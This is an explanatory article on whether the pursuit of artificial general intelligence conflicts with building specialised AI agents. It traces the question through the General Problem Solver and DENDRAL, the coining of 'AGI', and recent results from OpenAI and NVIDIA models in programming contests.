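# Do the pursuit of artificial general intelligence and the building of specialised AI agents conflict?

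## What the two pursuits are and how they could conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hoped-for AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. A specialised system is one that its builders designed, trained or equipped for one kind of task, such as playing chess; older texts call this narrow AI. Researchers have pursued both for most of the history of artificial intelligence, and they disagree about how the two pursuits relate. Some think that aiming at AGI draws effort away from more useful specialised systems, while others think that work on specialised systems draws effort away from AGI. Still others think this disagreement is out of date because the best specialised systems now contain general ones.

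Any definition of AGI is provisional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts for policymakers, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is a much lower bar than the report's if "human performance" means the performance of people skilled at each task, since no single adult is good at nearly everything. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the term was coined independently in 1997 and 2001, and they propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived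 several years ago by some older definitions. By others, current systems still lack essential faculties. But all of these definitions require breadth, which a specialised system lacks.

### How a general model becomes a specialised agent

Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and people can then use it for many tasks. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, are a familiar example. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a computer program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

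Developers can turn such a model towards one kind of work in several ways, including two that change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data from one kind of task; a developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images so that it reads scans better. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to make outputs that score well more likely. For instance, a developer can train a model to program by rewarding it each time its code passes a set of tests.

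A scaffold, which some writers call a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure without changing the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a minimal example, an external calculator that helps a model with arithmetic. Developers can also increase test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering rather than in training. For example, a system might write fifty attempts at a programming problem and submit the one that passes the most tests.

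*SIA* (2026) presents a method for AI systems that improve themselves. Its "task-specific agent" combines an existing general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a scaffold made up of a fixed text that frames the task, code that runs the tools the model requests, code that puts its answers into the required format, and a grader that scores them. Such an agent can therefore be specialised through its scaffold, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or both.

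An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using a website. A program that searches for a flight, compares fares and buys the ticket is an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. They quote OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which requires that the language model direct its own process and its use of tools. A fixed script that files expense claims overnight arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model by a repeated loop, in which the agent acts, takes in the outcome and adapts its strategy.

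### Agency and generality

Nothing in these definitions of an agent concerns how many kinds of task the system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep the two matters apart by grading AI agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction.
- Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment. The grade rises with the size of the change and with the kind of environment, from a simulation, through one where people carry out the system's suggestions, to the physical world.
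- Goal complexity runs from a single aim that the agent pursues directly to aims that it must split into subgoals and balance against each other.
- Generality is the range of tasks, from one game at level 1 to the whole of human cognitive work at level 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's gradings show that one system can have more agency than another but less generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy and 4 for goal complexity, against 2, 2 and 3 for the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5. But the car gets 2 for generality and the chatbot gets 3. The table applies the same scales to four other kinds of system. The chess engine's grades are those they gave the Go program AlphaGo, and most of the coding agent's grades are those they gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The other two rows are estimates based on their descriptions of the levels.

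| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Protein-structure predictor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Customer-service agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It does this superbly but takes no further action, so it is specialised and hardly an agent. Sources disagree about its breadth. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes AlphaFold as narrow, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

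The customer-service agent and the coding agent raise a different difficulty. A shop may license another company's general model, connect it to the shop's order records and confine it to refunds and deliveries. The resulting agent is narrow if judged by what it does for the shop, but not if judged by the model it runs on. The same is true of a coding agent, which is why its generality could be 2 or 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools, and they leave open the question of when an agent becomes a different agent.

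Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on separate scales for performance, generality and autonomy. In Musser's example, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues also note that people might develop an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously. Generality and agency therefore don't require each other. Both general and specialised systems can act over many steps, so any conflict with the pursuit of AGI must come from specialisation.

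### The two positions

Those who favour specialised systems argue that pursuing generality takes effort away from systems that would work better and sooner. A system for one task needs data for that task only, and its builders can check whether it works. There is some evidence for their view. In the classification that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, the top level, performance beyond every human, included three narrow systems (AlphaFold and the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish) and no general one. General models have advanced a long way since, so the 2023 classification is stronger evidence that specialised systems succeed sooner than it is that they work better.

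In the more recent *Economy of Minds* (2026), AI agents bid against each other for the right to work on parts of a problem. On a set of financial research tasks, one generalist agent had access to all four tools while the specialised agents had fewer, yet the specialists kept winning auctions. *Economy of Minds* attributes this to the agents' instructions. The generalist's had to cover everything from tool formats to accounting consistency, while each specialist's fitted one narrow subproblem. However, the generalist had to divide the space in its prompt, not a training budget, so the result bears on how to instruct a model and is little evidence about which model to build.

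The opposing view, the convergence claim, is that work towards AGI and work on specialised agents are in practice the same research. It has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that general models are the best base for specialised agents, and the second is that specialised agents, when combined, approach generality.

There is direct evidence for using general models as the base for specialised agents. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared specialist and generalist models of the same architecture and found that the specialists typically did not outperform the generalists, even in their own domains. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026) describes ASPEC, a system that turns general models into specialists by giving each agent its own memory. Each agent works through training tasks, reflects on how they went and stores the lessons, and the system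 retrieves the relevant ones when a new question comes in. ASPEC matched or beat other agent systems in mathematics, question answering and coding.

Two people at Google have described ways that specialised work could contribute to general models. In *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, predicted that the current rush to build scaffolds would be useful for about twelve months, after which models would do natively what the scaffolds do now. If so, what specialists learn passes into the general model. His employer sells general models, but even he expected superintelligence in single fields, such as mathematics and finance, well before AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that when large models get better at coding, their general reasoning can improve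 as well, though he would like a lot more evidence of such transfer.

The idea that specialists add up to generality is harder to defend, because however many specialists one collects, there will be a task for which nobody built one. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. A defender can reply that a general model may call on the specialists and handle the remaining tasks itself. Whether this counts as one general system depends on how one measures. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, and by that measure every good specialist that a general model can call makes the system more capable. They concede the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if a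 person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

### Conflicts of methods, resources and aims

The two pursuits could conflict in their methods, the resources they use or their aims. Any one of these conflicts can arise without the others. For example, two teams that use the same techniques can still compete for the same computer chips.

A conflict of methods exists if a technique that improves specialists makes generalists worse, or the reverse. The best evidence would be a gain in a specialist that developers could not carry back into a general model without loss, given equal resources. It is not enough for a specialist to beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, because its builders may have put more resources into that task. Nor is it enough that fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities, since the developer can keep the original too. *ST-Bench* (2026), a set of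 scientific research tasks, illustrates part of a test for such a conflict. It covers several methods that automatically design workflows, which divide labour among AI agents, and trains each method both on a single task and on a group of related tasks. Two methods, AFlow and AutoAgents, scored much higher after training on a single task, while two others, GPTSwarm and MetaAgent, scored about the same or lower. Because the conflict appeared with some methods and not others on the same tasks, it seems to come from particular techniques rather than from specialisation itself.

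A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It concerns a model's excess loss on a task, Δ = L* − H, where L* is the smallest error in predicting the next piece of text that the model's internal representation permits, and H is the error that would remain even with full knowledge of the context and of the relevant state of the world. Excess loss cannot fall below zero, so a generalist with none over the whole mixture of tasks has none on any single task, and it equals every specialist on the specialist's own task. A specialist may treat two states of the world as the same because its own task never requires telling them apart, and it then has excess loss above zero on any task that does. Real models have limited size, data and training time, so the theorem does not rule out a conflict between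 the two pursuits, but it implies that any conflict of methods must come from those limits.

The two pursuits conflict over resources if one takes money, staff or computing power that the other would otherwise have kept. This last condition is hard to establish. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports a reorganisation that would be such a conflict only if the specialised work suffered and the staff or money went to general models. The pursuits can also support each other financially, as when customers of a specialised product pay for general research, or when a costly general model spares many specialist teams the expense of training their own.

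Markets may also favour generalist agents over specialists. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) modelled developers whose agents receive queries from a shared router, then replaced one generalist agent with a specialist. Every replacement drew less traffic than the generalist had. A mathematics specialist drew only 21% as much under one routing rule and 13% under another. Developers paid by traffic would therefore have a reason to build generalists, even where a specialist would serve some users better. The result holds for certain routing rules and may not hold where customers choose a tool for themselves.

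A conflict of aims exists if success in one pursuit would defeat the purpose of the other, even with shared methods and unlimited money. Most people who want a better protein predictor do not mind how it works, but some people want specialised AI because it is not general. The campaign essay Keep the Future Human distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which excels in its domain but lacks general intelligence, and from "tool AI", which enhances human capabilities. For someone who values specialised systems for their limits, a general model that does the same job better and more cheaply is no improvement. Evidence of this conflict would be a funder, law or company charter that rules out the general route even where it is easier. If those who pursue AGI mean different things by it, some of them may be in conflict with the advocates of specialised AI while others are not.

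## The General Problem Solver, DENDRAL and the naming of AGI

The disagreement over general and specialised AI is nearly as old as AI research. In 1957 three American researchers began work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve problems of every kind. In 1965 a group at Stanford University began DENDRAL, which only worked out the structures of molecules. DENDRAL was far more useful, and its success helped turn much of the field away from the search for general methods. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" spread decades later, partly as a protest against that turn.

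### How the General Problem Solver worked

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb suited only to that subject. They then asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed the General Problem Solver (GPS) to go through the same steps. GPS was therefore a theory of how people think as well as a tool. They described GPS in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959).

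GPS handles problems that someone has described in terms of objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a position in chess or a formula in algebra. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move turns one chess position into the next. Solving a problem means finding a chain of operators that turns the starting object into the desired one.

GPS searches for this chain by means-ends analysis. It compares the two objects, finds a difference, and looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator does not fit the object, making it fit becomes a smaller problem, which GPS tries to solve in the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate the idea with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can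 reach the shop by telephone.

One of their worked examples is a small puzzle in logic. P, Q and R stand for any three statements, and the task is to get from "R, and if not P then Q" to "Q or P, and R". Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied twelve rules for rewriting formulas, a list of possible differences ranked by difficulty, and a table of which rules affect which differences. GPS then went through these steps:

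| Formula so far | Difference from the goal | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "If–then" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

Before GPS found the rule in the second row, it picked one that exchanges "or" for "and", which does not fit an if–then formula. To make it fit, GPS would have had to remove the "if–then", which was the difficulty it had started with. It dropped that rule and tried the next one in the table. The whole solution took 16 goals and subgoals to make three changes to the formula.

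Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because they had separated its methods from its subject matter. To move from logic to trigonometry, they replaced the rules and the table and kept the methods. GPS could then prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

### Why it did not scale

The number of paths that a solver may have to explore grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If twelve operators apply at every step, there are about 62 billion sequences of ten steps. Means-ends analysis helps by ruling out operators that do not affect the current difference. If it left only three per step, there would be 59,049 sequences of ten steps, which a computer can manage, but still about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps. A good rule of thumb therefore lets a solver find longer solutions, but the number of paths still grows exponentially.

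GPS had a partial remedy, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called planning. It dropped some details from a problem, such as the order of the symbols, solved the simplified version, and used that solution as an outline for solving the original. An outline that correctly divided the twenty steps into four stretches of five would leave only 4 × 3⁵ = 972 sequences to try. But an outline might not work, and in their own example the first plan failed and GPS had to try another.

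GPS was also limited because somebody had to describe each subject to it beforehand. This is easy in logic, which has a short list of exact rules, but much harder for the trip to nursery school, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a car, or everyone who might help. Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped that GPS might one day manage such everyday reasoning. Ten years later George Ernst and Newell published a book about GPS that covered eleven tasks nobody needed a computer to solve, including the Tower of Hanoi and other small puzzles.

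Its inventors had partly foreseen this. They pointed out in 1959 that GPS used very little information about any particular subject, whereas a person who is good at trigonometry knows tricks such as turning everything into sines and cosines. They expected that, beyond a certain point, most of the program's general methods would serve to discover special methods for particular subjects. So even they thought that expert performance needed special methods, but the GPS of 1959 could learn almost none. Newell kept looking for a general theory of the mind for the rest of his career. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he worked increasingly on the inflexibility of these early programs, and in his last decade on a successor called Soar.

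### How DENDRAL worked

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, wanted to study how scientists arrive at hypotheses, using something more realistic than puzzles and games. According to *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by members of the project (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), in 1965 he asked Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, for a suitable scientific problem. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify unknown compounds there. He suggested interpreting mass spectra.

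A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments, and then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting spectrum shows how common the fragments of each mass are. A chemist has to work backwards from the spectrum to the molecule, which is difficult because the same atoms can fit together in many ways. Eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen can form 698 plausible molecules without rings, and for larger formulas the number runs into the millions.

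DENDRAL had three main parts. The core was a generator, based on a procedure of Lederberg's, that could list every possible structure for a given set of atoms exactly once. Before the generator started, a planner examined the spectrum and restricted which structures would be listed. A tester then predicted the spectrum of each remaining candidate and compared it with the real one.

The planner contained the chemists' rules, such as one for ketones. In a ketone, two chains of carbon atoms are attached to a carbon–oxygen unit whose mass is 28. If the chains have masses a and b, the whole molecule has mass M = a + b + 28. The molecule tends to break on either side of the unit, which gives fragments of mass x₁ = a + 28 and x₂ = b + 28. Because these masses add up to M + 28, the rule looks for two peaks in the spectrum with that sum, at least one of them high. It also looks for high peaks at x₁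 − 28 and x₂ − 28, the masses of the bare chains. For example, 4-octanone, one of the 698 candidates, has mass 128 and chains of mass 43 and 57, so the rule looks for peaks at 71 and 85, which add up to 156. Using rules like this, the planner cut the 698 candidates to two, and the tester then eliminated the wrong one.

DENDRAL's rules came from human experts. Early on, Lederberg showed the program to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, who saw that it worked but contained very little knowledge. From then on, the group asked experts what they knew about the problem that was missing from the program. A chemist from Djerassi's laboratory worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan almost daily to identify that knowledge.

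The rules made an enormous difference, as Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg show in their 1971 paper *On Generality and Problem Solving*. The table below gives their results for three larger molecules. The final column adds evidence from another laboratory technique, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how many methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each) the molecule contains.

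| Molecule | Possible structures | Left after the mass-spectrum rules | Left after adding NMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl amine | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Amine problems took about half a second each, compared with a few minutes for the earlier ketones and ethers. Feigenbaum and his co-authors estimated that the special methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general methods in the program. This figure compares methods within DENDRAL, so it measures how much the chemical rules helped, not how DENDRAL compared with GPS.

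### Knowledge against general method

DENDRAL's designers had first tried a more general approach. The tester contained a broad theory of how molecules break up, and the generator used it to assess every partial structure. This was too slow. The theory also suited the generator badly, because it was most reliable about the ends of a molecule and the generator built from the middle outwards. The planner's rules worked better because they covered only the small part of the theory that mattered for one family of molecules.

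From this experience Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, and that a simple method of reasoning is enough if the knowledge is good. This became known as the knowledge principle. The slogan "knowledge is power" reached print in the 1971 paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues, which was based on a 1968 talk. Newell accepted the trade-off too, writing in a passage the paper quotes that a method's generality is inversely related to its power, because a solver can exploit each extra condition in a problem.

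The previous section proposed testing for a conflict of methods by asking whether a specialist's gain could be carried back into a general system without loss. DENDRAL's gain could not, because the ketone rule is fast only by applying to nothing but ketones, and it doesn't help with algebra or even with most of chemistry. Giving GPS the same rules would have made it a chemistry program too. Experts could spend the same hours on rules for one subject or on better general methods, and in the 1960s the rules gave much better results.

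DENDRAL still depended on a general search, because the generator had to fill in whatever the rules left open, and Newell himself remarked on its strong links to the classical problem-solving programs. Lindsay and colleagues also concede that DENDRAL's success, at a time when general systems were failing, does not settle which approach is better. Their project tried to combine the two through a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, which tried to infer the rules from molecules with known structures and their spectra. If a general method could learn special knowledge in this way, the conflict between the approaches would be much smaller.

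Until then, people had to write the rules, and this became the main weakness of the expert systems that followed DENDRAL. The 1971 paper calls the work with chemists painstaking, and the designers had to start again with each new family of molecules. The approach that had worked for ketones and ethers failed on amines, for which they had to work out 31 central groups of atoms and the signs of each. Feigenbaum later called gathering knowledge the field's bottleneck. Companies bought expert systems in large numbers during the 1980s, but many gave them up when they found how much work it took to keep the rules up to date.

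Expert systems were also brittle, failing abruptly outside the cases their rules covered. DENDRAL's designers admitted that in most of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse, but a chemist could check its answers. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described a more dangerous case in his essay *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended drugs for bacterial infections. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, because it had no rules about keeping the patient alive during treatment. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera first.

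### The protest against specialisation

McCarthy wanted programs to have the common sense that doctors use without noticing it. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. In 2003 he complained that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s because researchers had given up on common-sense reasoning in favour of expert systems and small robots.

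In "Eye on the Prize" (1995), Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the field had drifted from general programs towards "performance programs", which are good at one thing, and that it was ready to turn back. He did not want to abandon specialised programs, and expected general programs to use them as tools, much as people do. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), he proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

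The employment test does not by itself require generality, because a developer could pass it with thousands of separate programs, one for the accountant, one for the bus driver and so on. Nilsson preferred a single system that starts with modest abilities and learns each job by instruction and practice, as a new employee does. The test has lasted longer than this advice. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) find the test's idea in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work.

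The protesters mostly objected to where researchers put their effort, so the conflict they alleged was over resources. It is hard to say how far they were right. NASA and the National Institutes of Health, which helped to pay for DENDRAL, had their own reasons to fund chemistry and would probably not have spent the money on general problem solvers otherwise. Competition for money from the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency is more plausible, because it funded both DENDRAL and general AI research. Feigenbaum did leave puzzles and games for chemistry, but he did so to study scientific reasoning. His group's stated aims included both modelling scientific inference and producing useful results for chemists, so they did not conflict with the generalists' aims.

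### A new name for the old goal

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. He was not trying to reform AI research, and few people noticed the phrase.

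The term caught on after others arrived at it independently a few years later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays on broadly capable machines, and Shane Legg, who had worked with him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book appeared in 2007, and annual conferences under the same name began in 2008.

Researchers disagree about how the name affected the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as an attempt to return to the original goal. She recalls that its users were frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because they thought such projects had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson,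 a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" that, in her view, arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems. She adds that many of the narrow goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance AI in general.

Both accounts can be true, since people may revive an old goal and insult their colleagues at the same time. Bryson's point about games is easier to check. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces a movement from narrow methods to somewhat more general ones. Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and scored positions with rules specific to chess. That approach did poorly at the board game Go, so researchers turned to sampling possible games at random, and then to neural networks that learn from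 examples and from playing against themselves. These learning methods apply to many games.

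## Contest programming: a specialised model, its general successor and the return of specialisation

Programming contests have clear rules and a score, as games do, and they test a skill that companies pay for. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA ran both specialised and general models on the problems of one contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which provides something close to a repeated experiment.

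The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each, so a perfect score is 600. Each answer is a program that must produce correct results within limits on time and memory. A problem has several subtasks, which are easier and harder versions of it with their own points. For example, a problem might ask for the shortest route through a network of towns. A program that tries every route could solve a subtask with ten towns, but a subtask with a hundred thousand towns would need an efficient algorithm. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best submission on each subtask counts. About one contestant in twelve receives a gold medal.

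The limit on submissions matters more to AI developers than to students. A model can write thousands of programs for one problem, but perhaps a handful are correct, and the developer has to pick them out without seeing the official tests.

### AlphaCode and o1-ioi

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, credit DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) with first making this approach competitive. AlphaCode wrote about 100,000 programs per problem, grouped those that behaved alike and submitted ten. It did about as well as the average entrant on CodeForces, a programming contest website. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs per problem and did better than 85% of entrants.

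OpenAI used a similar method for the IOI in 2024. It already had o1, a general model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and to write and run code as it went. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe how they turned o1 into a specialist called o1-ioi. They continued the reinforcement learning from where o1 had stopped, but now concentrated on hard programming problems and on the IOI's submission format. They then designed a procedure for the contest:

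1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model one subtask at a time.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that produced random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. El-Kishky and colleagues kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until they had 256.
4. They ran every candidate program on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
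5. They ranked the clusters by the average score of their programs. A program scored well if a separately trained scoring function rated it highly and if it passed both the public tests and the model's own. A cluster lost points each time they submitted something from it, which kept them from spending all 50 submissions on one idea.
6. They submitted the top program from the top cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After solving a subtask, they used its solution to reject candidates for harder subtasks that gave different outputs on the same inputs.

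They chose the weights in the fifth step by simulating submissions on problems from earlier years. Hardly any of this would help o1 summarise a contract, or even build a website. The table shows the results of this specialisation and of the later model o3. CodeForces ratings work like chess ratings, and the percentages are the share of human competitors each system outperformed.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
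|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 (89%) | |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 (93%) | 156, choosing programs at random |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-built strategy | 2214 (98%) | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 (99.8%) | 395.64 |

The extra training raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the strategy added another 407, 285 of which came from a simple rule that rejected any program that failed the public tests. At the IOI, o1-ioi finished at the 49th percentile. The strategy earned 57 points more than choosing programs at random would have. Without a limit on submissions, the 10,000 programs the model had written would have earned 362.14 points, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The strategy therefore recovered only a little over a quarter of the points that random selection would have missed.

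### How o3 replaced the strategy

OpenAI trained its next model, o3, with much more reinforcement learning. El-Kishky and colleagues tested it without the clusters, the ranking or the division into subtasks. They collected 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold, with less than a tenth as many programs as o1-ioi had written.

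El-Kishky and colleagues think that o3 no longer needed the strategy because it had learned to do some of the same work within a single answer. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility. This program was too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. In the paper's example, o3 generated random strings of the letters a and b, up to four characters long, ran both programs on each string, and checked that the answers agreed.

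Nobody instructed o3 to do this. El-Kishky and colleagues say that such strategies emerged from the reinforcement learning, which could happen if developers reward a model whenever its final program is correct. The model occasionally compares its program with a slower one, finds a mistake and corrects it, and so earns a reward it would otherwise have missed. Training then makes that sequence of steps more likely.

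However, the comparison between o1-ioi and o3 was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, so o3's lead may come from the amount of training rather than from its generality. OpenAI has not published how much of that training consisted of programming problems. Also, o1-ioi competed live, while El-Kishky and colleagues tested o3 after the contest, using a later version than the one they tested on CodeForces, with newer training data. They found no sign of the IOI problems in that data, which ended before the contest, so o3 probably had not memorised the solutions. A controlled test of specialisation would start with two copies of the same model and give them equal computation, training one only on programming and the other on all kinds of task.

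The results do show that the gain from this specialisation could pass into a general model. Unlike DENDRAL's ketone rule, checking a fast program against a slow one helps with many kinds of problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points, and neither model used a special strategy.

### The general models of 2025

A year later OpenAI scored 533.29 points at IOI 2025, which would have placed it sixth among 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), OpenAI trained no model for the event and used a group of general reasoning models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the best of them was the unmodified model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scaffold was much simpler than in 2024, with another model and a simple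 rule choosing which programs to submit. Brown suggested that by the following year the model might do better on its own than with any scaffold his team could devise.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three have five hours to solve 12 problems and get credit only for complete solutions. At the 2025 finals OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog (2025), said that the company had not trained any model for the ICPC or built a special scaffold. GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the last problem on its ninth submission. The models could run code but had no access to the internet.

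These entries were therefore general in one important sense, since one model did well in both mathematics and programming and another was an ordinary product. But a company can avoid training for a particular contest and still train heavily on problems of the same kind. Google did so for its ICPC entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved 10 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say they used reinforcement learning on some of the hardest coding problems. During the contest, several Gemini agents proposed solutions, tested them and revised them based on one another's attempts. OpenAI's statements do not rule out similar training. The ICPC's organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not examine the system that produced them.

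OpenAI still used a small scaffold at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes it as a way to use more computation on each problem. The model, comparable to the GPT-5.6 that OpenAI was about to release, solved all five algorithm problems, including two that no human finalist solved. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the contest's other division, for open-ended optimisation, in which it had come second the year before.

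Hand-built strategies remained valuable for weaker models. Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA applied one much like o1-ioi's to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They generated 5,000 programs per subtask, clustered them by output, and had the model judge clusters against each other in pairs. This raised the score on IOI 2025 from 300.10 points with random selection to 446.75, enough for gold. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277.36, worse than random selection, although El-Kishky and colleagues had found a similar rule good enough for o3. The clustering strategy also took a lot of computation, using about 14.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) to write and judge the programs.

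### NVIDIA's specialists

In September 2026 a group that included several of the same researchers published *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026), the most detailed study so far of what specialisation adds. They started with two of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-3-Ultra, and specialised them to produce Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion at a time, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

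They collected 22,000 training problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites, leaving out those they would use for testing. Another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote worked solutions, including improvements to earlier attempts. They fine-tuned Nano on 1.2 million of these in three passes, and Ultra on 477,642 in one. They then gave Nano a round of reinforcement learning, rewarding a program with 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise. They skipped this step for Ultra, partly because it would have cost too much.

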